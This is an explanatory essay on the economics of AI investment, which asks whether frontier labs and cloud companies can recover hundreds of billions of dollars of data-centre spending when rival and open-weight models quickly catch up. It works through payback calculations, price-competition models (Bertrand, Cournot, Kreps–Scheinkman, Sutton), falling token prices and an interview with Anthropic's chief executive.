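# AI investment without a durable moat: competition, commitments and debt

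## Why does AI spending depend on a lasting advantage?

AI companies sell the use of models, computer programs that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks. Building models and running them for customers both require data centres full of specialised chips. Four American technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, known as capital expenditure. The companies will recover this money only if they can spend years selling computing power, or products that run on it, for well above the cost of operating it. In most industries, rivals copy a profitable product and sell it for less. Analysts disagree about whether this will happen in AI.

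### Who pays whom

The best-known frontier labs, which train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs sell subscriptions to consumers and offices, and they charge software developers by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. They spend much of this revenue on computing power. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that own data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that buy AI chips largely with debt and rent them out. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Some companies fit more than one category. Alphabet also owns a frontier lab, and Meta, a hyperscaler that builds mainly for its own use, announced its first frontier model with its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

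In *Follow the Money*, the investor Tyler Newton (2026) divided these payments into money that enters the industry from outside and money that only moves around within it. Customers' payments come from outside, as do venture capital, loans and the profits of the hyperscalers' older businesses. Google's purchases from Nvidia are internal. So is part of Microsoft's investment of roughly $13 billion in OpenAI, because some of it was in credits that OpenAI spent on Microsoft's cloud. Newton sees nothing fraudulent in such loops, but only customers' payments can repay the industry as a whole. Newton put those payments at $116–140 billion a year in mid-2026, against about $2.3 trillion of outside investment over 2024–2026. Company disclosures account for $72 billion of the revenue figure, and most of the rest is Newton's estimate.

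Nvidia books a chip sale as revenue at once, and its operating profit was about 60% of revenue over the latest twelve months in Newton's table. The buyer spreads the cost of the chips over five years or more and has to earn it back in that time. The risk of a disappointing return therefore falls on the owners of data centres, and on the labs that have promised to rent them, before it falls on chip makers.

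Company guidance gives the scale. The table follows the count that Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, made after the third-quarter results.

| Company | 2026 capital expenditure, as planned in January | As planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
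| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion of it. In July, Newton had put the year's total at about $775 billion with Oracle included. Not all of this is AI spending. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and some of that went to ordinary cloud computing.

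### What it takes to get the money back

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Commoditisation happens when rival products become interchangeable and buyers choose by price, which usually lowers gross margins. A moat is a durable advantage that prevents commoditisation. Rivals cannot copy or undercut it, so the company can keep its prices above cost for years.

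An investment pays for itself if the cash it brings in, after running costs, is worth at least what the investor paid. Later cash is worth less than earlier cash, because the investor could have put the money to work elsewhere in the meantime, so each year's cash has to be discounted:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t}{(1+r)^t} \;\ge\; C$$

Here *C* is the cost of the asset, *T* is its useful life in years, *r* is the yearly return investors require, and *m* is the cash margin in year *t*. The cash margin is receipts from customers minus electricity, staff and other running costs.

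If $100 billion of computing capacity lasts five years and investors require a 10% return, it has to earn about $26.4 billion a year after running costs, assuming this margin is the same every year. After one year the investors are owed $110 billion, and the first year's margin reduces that to $83.6 billion. The balance falls to $65.6 billion, $45.8 billion and $24.0 billion over the next three years, and the fifth year's margin clears it. To earn that margin, an owner who keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after running costs needs $44 billion of sales a year, while an owner who keeps 30 cents needs $88 billion.

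All of this assumes the margin lasts five years. The next table uses the same $100 billion cost and 10% return, and varies only how long the margin lasts.

| Course of the cash margin | Margin needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| Constant for six years | $23.0 billion |
| Constant for five years | $26.4 billion |
| Falls by 20% a year over five years | $37.7 billion |
| Constant for three years, then nothing | $40.2 billion |
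| Constant for two years, then nothing | $57.6 billion |

AI spending depends on a lasting advantage because a company with a two-year lead has to earn more than twice as much per year as one with a five-year lead to recover the same investment, while it is still persuading customers to buy. Very high early margins could make up for a short lead, and so could equipment that stays useful for longer. Late demand is less of a problem for buildings, which stay useful for longer than chips. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years and its data centres over seven to 40, and Fitzgerald quotes the company as putting about 35% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into the data centres.

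The need for a lasting advantage matters before the money is spent. Afterwards the money is a sunk cost that the owner cannot recover, so it makes sense to keep the machines running at any price above their operating cost. A data centre that will never repay its investors can therefore keep competing with others that might.

By Newton's figures, labs and software companies were paying about $55 billion a year for computing power, against a cumulative infrastructure investment of $2.1 trillion. That is a yield of 2.6%, compared with the 26.4% required in the worked example. The comparison is rough. Some of the 2026 equipment was not yet running, and much of the hyperscalers' capacity serves advertising and other older businesses, both of which make the yield look too low. However, the $55 billion is what the owners receive before they pay for electricity and staff, which makes the yield look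 too high. Newton calculated that even if these payments more than tripled by 2027, the yield would reach only 5.5%, because the investment would also have grown.

### From "no moat" to "access to capital"

The argument that AI companies lack a moat dates from early in the boom. In April 2023 a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, circulated an internal memo. The following month Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it gave one employee's opinion, which they did not share.

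Sernau wrote about open-source AI. Meta had developed a model called LLaMA, someone had leaked its trained parameters, and within weeks hobbyists and university groups were adapting it on ordinary computers. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments, for about $100. One adapted model, Vicuna, cost $300 to train. When researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare another, Koala, with ChatGPT, more than half of the answers favoured Koala or expressed no preference. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that departing researchers would carry its methods to competitors anyway, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Sernau also argued that very large models were slowing Google down.

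That last judgement now looks wrong. The $300 paid for adjusting a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense, and Vicuna's makers also trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so the cheap imitation depended on expensive models. The labs went on to build larger and costlier systems that outperformed anything a hobbyist could make. Sernau was more accurate about secrecy, since methods did spread quickly from one well-funded lab to the next.

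In February 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *The Deep Research problem* that the labs had "no moat or defensibility except access to capital". He was responding to OpenAI's release of Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports. Perplexity, a much smaller company, announced a similar product a few days later. Evans also thought that the best way to handle a model's errors was to build the model into other software that could manage them. Customers would then hardly notice if the developer replaced the model with a competitor's. *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports that at a conference that May, Evans pointed to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had built a rival model with about $1.6 billion. Sernau had thought that anyone with a laptop could catch up, while Evans thought it took a billion dollars or more, which plenty of companies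 had.

Access to capital keeps out small companies but does little to protect rich ones from each other, which a moat must do if they are to recover their investment. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent frontier models and described heavy spending as possibly no more than "a seat at the table". These organisations had nothing like the network effect that tied people to Windows, which became more useful as more people used it. Developers wrote programs for Windows because the users were there, and users bought it for the programs, so no competitor could break in with money alone.

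Evans allows that the cost of each new generation could rise until only two or three companies can afford it, as happened with airliners and advanced chips. Those companies might still earn low margins, particularly if some of them treat models as a cheap input to other businesses. He also allows that a model that kept learning from its users might create a network effect, and that exclusive data might give one company an edge. In his May 2026 slides, *AI eats the world*, Evans argues that labs can charge according to what the work is worth to the customer while demand exceeds supply, but that pricing power in the long term is "unlikely".

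Some of the biggest spenders see AI models as broadly interchangeable. Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that "every model is substitutable", and Amazon's, Andy Jassy, as expecting at least half a dozen comparably good ones. Both companies have an interest in this view, because they rent computing power to many customers and interchangeable models would give them more bargaining power over the labs. Joshi concludes that the advantage passes to whoever can finance and run the infrastructure most cheaply.

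### Three questions that people often merge

People who argue about an AI "bubble" tend to treat three questions as one: whether AI is valuable, whether the companies selling it keep that value, and whether those companies survive until the money comes in. Evidence about one of these questions does very little to answer the others.

There is good evidence that AI is valuable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use AI weekly and finds that people adopted it faster than the personal computer. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Businesses are clearly buying AI, but Evans is less positive about consumers, noting that only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages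 in 2025.

The sellers of a useful product may not keep much of the value it creates. Airlines have been useful to almost everyone for eight decades but have typically earned net margins of 2–4%, as the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack*. They expect AI to create enormous value but doubt that the labs can capture much of it by selling access to models alone. To show how much margins matter, they assume that the industry must recoup $4–8 trillion over five years from a net margin of 5%, which would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. That overstates the problem, because net margin is what remains after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life. A company with any positive net margin is therefore already covering the cost of its equipment. Under the payback condition above, with the same five years and a 10% return, $4–8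 trillion requires about $1.1–2.1 trillion of cash margin a year. That is far more attainable than $16 trillion of revenue, but still many times what all AI customers were paying in mid-2026.

Whether a company survives heavy AI spending depends on when the returns arrive and how long investors will wait. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs and capital expenditure. By Fitzgerald's count, the four big spenders' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Alphabet could raise this money easily because it is very profitable and investors trust it.

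Evans quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing the very worst case as having "just pre-built for a couple of years". In the worked example, two idle years at the start of a five-year life would destroy $45.8 billion of the $100 billion. Meta, which still made an operating profit of $13 billion in the third quarter, could absorb such a loss over time. But a company that relies on leverage, meaning debt or other fixed obligations that enlarge its owners' gains and losses, must keep making payments during those two years. It can run out of cash before the customers come, even if they come exactly as it predicted.

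## How do rival models push prices down?

A rival with an equally good model can undercut a lab until the lab's sales no longer repay the cost of training. A rival with a slightly worse model limits the premium customers will pay for the better one. The damage depends on how quickly rivals catch up and on how much demand grows when prices fall.

### Identical models

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the extreme case in 1883. In it, two companies sell the same product, each has enough capacity to serve the whole market, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Suppose two labs each spend $2 on electricity, chips and staff to produce a million tokens, and both charge $10. If one lowers its price to $9.90, it wins all the customers and nearly doubles its profit. The other lab then does better by charging $9.80 than by selling nothing. The cuts continue until both charge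 $2, at which point neither can gain by cutting further.

Economists call the $2 the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. It excludes training, which is a sunk cost. A lab that spent $1 billion on training is still better off selling at $2.01 than losing the customer, so competition between just two labs leaves nothing to repay the $1 billion.

The closest case in AI is the market for running open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can use them, and many hosts sell the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this market with data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between hundreds of models. The number of companies running models for customers grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of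 them offered some of the same models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Hosts can accept such low prices because they did not pay for the training.

Even so, open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, so most buyers did not treat them as interchangeable with closed ones. Bertrand's assumption that sellers have spare capacity often fails too. A lab with no free chips cannot serve its rival's customers, so it has little reason to undercut. Microsoft's unmet demand suggests that spare chips are scarce. Prices can also stay up when there are few sellers or when customers find it hard to switch.

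### What a lead is worth

When one model is better than the rest, its owner can charge more, up to a limit:

$$p_L \le p_F + (v_L - v_F)$$

Here *p* is the price of a task and *v* is its value to the buyer, while *L* and *F* mark the leader's and follower's models. If competition has pushed the follower's price down to its running cost, the leader's margin is at most the extra value its model gives the buyer minus the extra cost of running it.

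Suppose a company uses AI to repair faults in its software, and each successful repair is worth $20. The follower charges 50 cents per attempt and its model succeeds 80% of the time, while the leader's succeeds 90% of the time. The extra successes are worth $2 per attempt, so the company will pay the leader up to $2.50. If the follower's model improves to 88%, that limit drops to 90 cents, even though the leader's model is as good as before. If the leader's model costs $1 per attempt to run, the leader now loses money on every sale. A company whose repairs are worth only $2 each would have paid the leader at most 70 cents, even before the follower improved.

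Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play chose much less capable ones.

OpenAI's pricing in the summer of 2026 shows how a follower can limit what a leader charges. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% five weeks later. Woolf notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, Luna at its old price would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

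### How followers catch up

Labs that trail the leaders usually have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI doubts that such labs can fully close a tenfold gap, but it describes several ways to narrow it.

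Followers can copy the leaders' methods. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and just knowing that something can be done helps. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes efficiency methods that DeepSeek developed and published. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation. However, the leaders can copy such methods too, and a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

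Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, favours followers more clearly. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1's answers scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but by less than tenfold. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it gives up the revenue from selling that model.

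When a lab releases an open-weight model, it gives everyone the result of its training. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model until then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. One lab that gives its model away can start Bertrand's price war among all the companies selling models of that quality. This pressure would weaken if the labs stopped publishing their weights, and both Meta and Alibaba have wavered about publishing theirs.

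The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the chips for a $1 billion training run would cost about $300 million three years later. The lower cost makes it easier for rivals to match an old model, but the leaders buy the same chips and have increased the computing power in their training runs fivefold a year.

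The leaders' extra spending may also buy less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading lab with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. They measure quality by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, and assume that it falls with computing power *C* as follows:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

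No amount of computing power removes the final 1.7. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes only about 30% of the rest. The paper assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, so the meek developer's effective computing power grows 3.92-fold a year at no extra cost. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, which brings its growth to about 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, or about 10²⁰ operations, the gap between them after *t* years is:

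$$\Delta L(t) = 1070\left[(3.92^t \cdot 10^{20})^{-0.155} - (14^t \cdot 10^{20})^{-0.155}\right]$$

With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years the leader is spending about 336,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09 because both models are approaching the same floor.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The model also assumes that both developers learn from the same fixed body of human text, whereas labs now also train models by trial and error and on data that models generate. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about such cases. In their model, the leader also keeps its advantage longer on tasks where several steps must all succeed.

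Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence that diminishing returns erase a leader's advantage. On a test of general knowledge, the best models priced at $0.50–$1 per million tokens have moved much closer to the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. Even if diminishing returns do erase a lead, they would take longer to do so than AI chips typically last. Followers who catch up within months do so mainly by copying and distilling.

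### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index and measures how much earlier a closed model reached the score of the best open-weight one. It found an average lag of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table also includes other results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a UK AI Security Institute finding reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and yaroslavvb's calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

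| Published | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General capability, one model (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
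| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer lag is probably closer to what customers experience. Grogan's claim that open models "have reached frontier performance" is therefore too strong, but a lead of less than a year is short for an investment that takes five years to pay back.

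Closed rivals can catch up even faster. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and two days later OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, which Woolf found comparable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 62 frontier models on OpenRouter week by week. Within twelve weeks of its launch period, the median model had lost half of its share of revenue, and after a year it kept about 4% of its original share. Newer models from other companies took four fifths of the lost share.

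A shrinking share of a growing market can still bring in a lot of money. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, and the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before. But OpenRouter grew faster than the big labs did, and Zhang and colleagues put the fall in revenue at 67–78% when they use the labs' growth instead. OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly.

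### Falling prices and falling margins

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that were the best value when they appeared, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. Both estimates are highly uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals of 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 26 respectively. For software engineering, they had too few models to be confident that the cost had fallen.

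Other estimates are of the same order. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the total cost fell about threefold. Zhang and colleagues, whose data run to October 2026, find that prices adjusted for quality fell by about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, of 9- to 900-fold a year, did not account for newer models often using more tokens to answer the same question.

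A lab that halves its price because its running costs have halved keeps the same gross margin. To separate falling costs from shrinking margins, *The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models, which sell close to cost. On the science questions, their price fell 4.6-fold a year, against 5.3-fold for all models, so shrinking margins would explain only a factor of about 1.2. In mathematics, the same comparison gives a factor of 2.5. Cheaper chips contributed a factor of about 1.4, and better algorithms about 3. Technical progress therefore accounts for most of the fall, although the error ranges are too wide to be precise about the rest.

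An investor loses when prices fall faster than costs. The $100 billion of computing capacity in the earlier example has to earn $26.4 billion a year for five years to give its owners a 10% return. If competition halves that margin after two years, the present value of the five years' income is:

$$\frac{26.4}{1.1}+\frac{26.4}{1.1^2}+\frac{13.2}{1.1^3}+\frac{13.2}{1.1^4}+\frac{13.2}{1.1^5}\approx 73$$

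The owners fall short by about $27 billion. If they had foreseen that their margin would halve, they would have needed about $36 billion in each of the first two years to break even. If owners keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales before a price cut and their costs stay the same, a 30% fall in price is enough to halve the margin.

### Do buyers keep paying for the newest model?

Defenders of the spending reply that these figures cover old capability, while the labs earn their money from new capability, for which they can charge more. As older capability gets cheaper, people also find more uses for it, so total spending can rise even as the price per token falls.

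The evidence from 2025 largely supports them. Demirer and colleagues found that the best models of 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, yet the average price buyers paid per token hardly changed because they moved to better models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found heavy use of expensive models and concluded that AI models were not yet a commodity. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best model on its benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, mainly because the best models do much more computation for each answer.

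List prices in 2026 are a harder test of the reply. These are Woolf's figures, in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model processed earlier in the same conversation.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |
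| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The most expensive models stayed at $10 for input and $50 for output, as expected if the reply is right, while all the models priced below them got cheaper. There was also a partly hidden cut at the top, because cached input costs a quarter as much on Fable 5.1 as it did on its predecessor. Cached input makes up most of the tokens when AI agents write software.

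However, labs could charge a premium for any particular capability only briefly. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as Astra, which OpenAI had announced 26 days earlier at five times the price. Similarly, Woolf judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 better than the three-week-old Fable 5.1, and it costs less than half as much for input and output. Labs can keep charging the top price only by releasing better models, each of which they have to pay for. Costs fell too, at least at Anthropic, which said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to run than Opus 5.

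Spending on tokens kept rising, but more slowly by the end of the year. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level while total spending grew. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell by 39% in November and spending rose by 8%, after growing by 40% in October. It does not say who collected the data. Part of the price drop may reflect a shift towards cheap models, since the article mentions growing use of models from DeepSeek and Tencent.

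A price cut raises total spending only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one, meaning that a 1% cut increases purchases by more than 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above one from daily price differences between hosts of the same model. Some of those buyers were only switching hosts, so the market as a whole probably responds less. *State of AI* also found weak responses overall, with some exceptions among cheap, fast models. If the lower price had caused all of November's extra use, the elasticity would be about 1.2, but use was already growing quickly. Better models and new customers therefore probably explain more of the growth in spending than price cuts do.

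Data-centre owners care about what a chip earns per hour, which has held up better than the price of a token. EconoTimes reports that in November rents at companies other than the hyperscalers rose by 10.9% for Nvidia's B200 chip and by 4.4% for the A100, which dates from 2020. A chip can earn as much from cheaper tokens if it produces more of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the price of a token could fall by about 43% a year without reducing what each unit of computing power earns, provided customers buy all the extra tokens. A lab that rents chips at current rates is worse off, because its costs per chip are rising while competition lowers its prices.

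## What could protect an AI company's margins?

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how AI labs would ever make a profit. Amodei answered that AI would resemble cloud computing, where three or four companies share the market and all make money. High entry costs are the usual reason a market has few sellers. Starting a frontier lab might take $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and another competitor would push down the margins that had attracted the money. Amodei added that models differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of programming, so buyers do not choose on price alone. He expected margins that were "not astronomical" but also not zero.

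Amodei had a financial interest in this answer. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round that month, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies.

Patel pointed out that three leading labs already existed and none of them made a profit. Amodei replied that each model makes money, but the next one costs so much more that the company loses money. In his example, with invented numbers, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. That is a $2 billion profit, but meanwhile the lab is spending $10 billion on the next model. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets level off, because those budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

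Patel doubted that levelling off would help, because a lab that stopped training new models would keep its margins for about two months. Customers pay extra only for a model that is better than the alternatives, so the lab's profits would depend on continual progress. Patel also argued that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which capable AI would make abundant, and that few technologies spread as fast as AI algorithms.

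Amodei disagreed that profits depend on endless progress, since cloud companies earn margins on nearly identical services. But he allowed one exception. If AI models can build AI models, that ability could spread until "there's no moat around anything at all". He regards this as the commoditisation of the whole economy, not of AI in particular, and thinks it is a long way off. Lenders with loans secured against data centres would be no better off if the whole economy were commoditised rather than AI alone.

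The comparison with cloud computing is also weaker than it looks. A cloud customer keeps its databases and software on the provider's machines, and moving them can take years. Unlike a cloud company, an AI company has to replace its main product every few months to keep its customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google make it easier to switch models by selling Claude alongside competing models on their clouds.

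### Three sellers, positive margins and losses

Amodei said that a market with few firms settles at a "Cournot equilibrium", after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose 1838 theory Bertrand was criticising. Bertrand's sellers choose prices. Cournot's choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. Suppose the price falls in a straight line as the total quantity *Q* grows:

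$$p = a - bQ$$

Here *a* is the highest price any buyer would pay, and *b* is how much the price falls with each extra unit. There are *n* firms with the same unit cost *c*, and each produces *q*. By selling one more unit, a firm gains the markup *p* − *c*, but it also lowers the price of everything else it sells, which costs it *bq*. It stops expanding when the two are equal. Since *Q* = *nq*, this gives:

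$$a - bnq - c = bq \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{a-c}{b(n+1)}, \qquad p - c = \frac{a-c}{n+1}$$

A monopolist's markup is half the gap between *a* and *c*, and with three firms it is a quarter of that gap. The markup approaches zero only when there are many firms, so Amodei is right that competition among three labs need not eliminate their margins.

However, the unit cost *c* leaves out training. Each firm's yearly profit before training is the markup times the quantity, and it has to cover *F*, the yearly cost of developing models:

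$$\frac{(a-c)^2}{b(n+1)^2} \ge F$$

In the next table, a million tokens cost $2 to produce, as in the earlier example, and no buyer would pay more than $12 for them. Each extra billion of these million-token units lowers the price by $1. Every lab has to spend $5 billion each year training a new model.

| Number of labs | Price | Gross margin | Profit per lab before training | Profit after training |
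|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | 71% | $25.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 2 | $5.33 | 63% | $11.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 3 | $4.50 | 56% | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | $4.00 | 50% | $4.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 6 | $3.43 | 42% | $2.0 billion | −$3.0 billion |

With four labs, each keeps half of its sales revenue but still loses $1 billion a year. If a model stays competitive for only six months, each lab needs two new models a year, and even with three labs, each loses money. Profitability therefore depends heavily on whether the market ends up with three labs, four (Amodei's estimate was "three, maybe four"), or the half-dozen organisations that Evans counted.

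In theory, labs that lose money will leave the market until the rest can cover their costs, but this could take a long time. Alphabet and Meta can pay for models out of advertising profits, and labs can't recover what they spent training existing models by leaving.

### Why scarce chips keep prices up

Labs publish price lists, so they look more like Bertrand's sellers than Cournot's. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983) why prices might stay at Cournot's level anyway. In their model, two firms first decide how much capacity to build and then compete on price. A firm that is already selling all it can produce gains nothing from cutting its price. Both firms foresee this, so they build only enough capacity to produce Cournot's quantities and then charge Cournot's price.

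Suppose $1.50 of the $2 cost is for chips, which a lab has to order in advance, and $0.50 is for electricity and other running costs. Two labs each build enough capacity for 3.33 billion units a year. They sell all of it at $5.33 a unit and each earn $11.1 billion before training costs, as in the table.

Now suppose both labs expect more customers than come, and each builds capacity for 6 billion units. The chips are a sunk cost, so an extra unit costs only $0.50. When the price is high, a lab with idle machines can profit by undercutting its competitor. When the price gets low enough, a lab does better to charge more and serve only the customers its competitor has no room for. Prices never settle, and on average each lab earns what it could make from those leftover customers alone. The most it could make from them is $7.6 billion after running costs, by selling 2.75 billion units at $3.25.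 The chips cost $9 billion, so each lab loses $1.4 billion before paying for training.

Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that the customers who value the product most get the cheap units. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that under other assumptions prices end up below Cournot's level, even when firms choose their capacity freely.

In late 2026 chips were scarce enough for the theory to apply. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year ones. Anthropic still bought $5 billion of short-term computing power that quarter. But the shortage is also why labs are ordering so much. Anthropic alone has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, most of them for computing power and infrastructure. If all the labs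 expect the same growth and it falls short, they will have spare capacity at the same time, and the margins that justified the orders will shrink. More efficient software has a similar effect because it lets existing chips serve more customers. OpenAI made its steep cut to Luna's price while chips were still scarce.

### Research budgets that grow with the market

In the Cournot example, growth in demand lets in more competitors. With four times as many buyers at every price, seven labs instead of three could each cover a $5 billion training bill. The British economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some large industries stay concentrated anyway. Some sunk costs, such as the cost of a minimum-size factory, don't depend on the size of the market. Companies choose how much to spend on others, such as advertising and research, and can win customers by spending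 more than their competitors. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs. Winning customers is worth more in a bigger market, so the leading companies raise their budgets and newcomers have to match them.

In a simple version of Sutton's model, firms choose the quality of their product and then compete as Cournot described. Raising quality by 1% raises the research budget by γ%, and new firms enter until profits only just cover research. The number of firms is then:

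$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n} = \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

In the formula, the number of firms a market has room for does not depend on the market's size. If γ is about 2.7, so that a 10% better product costs 29% more, there is room for three firms whether the market is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion. If γ is 4.5, there is room for four. With *n* firms, research takes up 1/*n* of revenue, which is a third when there are three firms.

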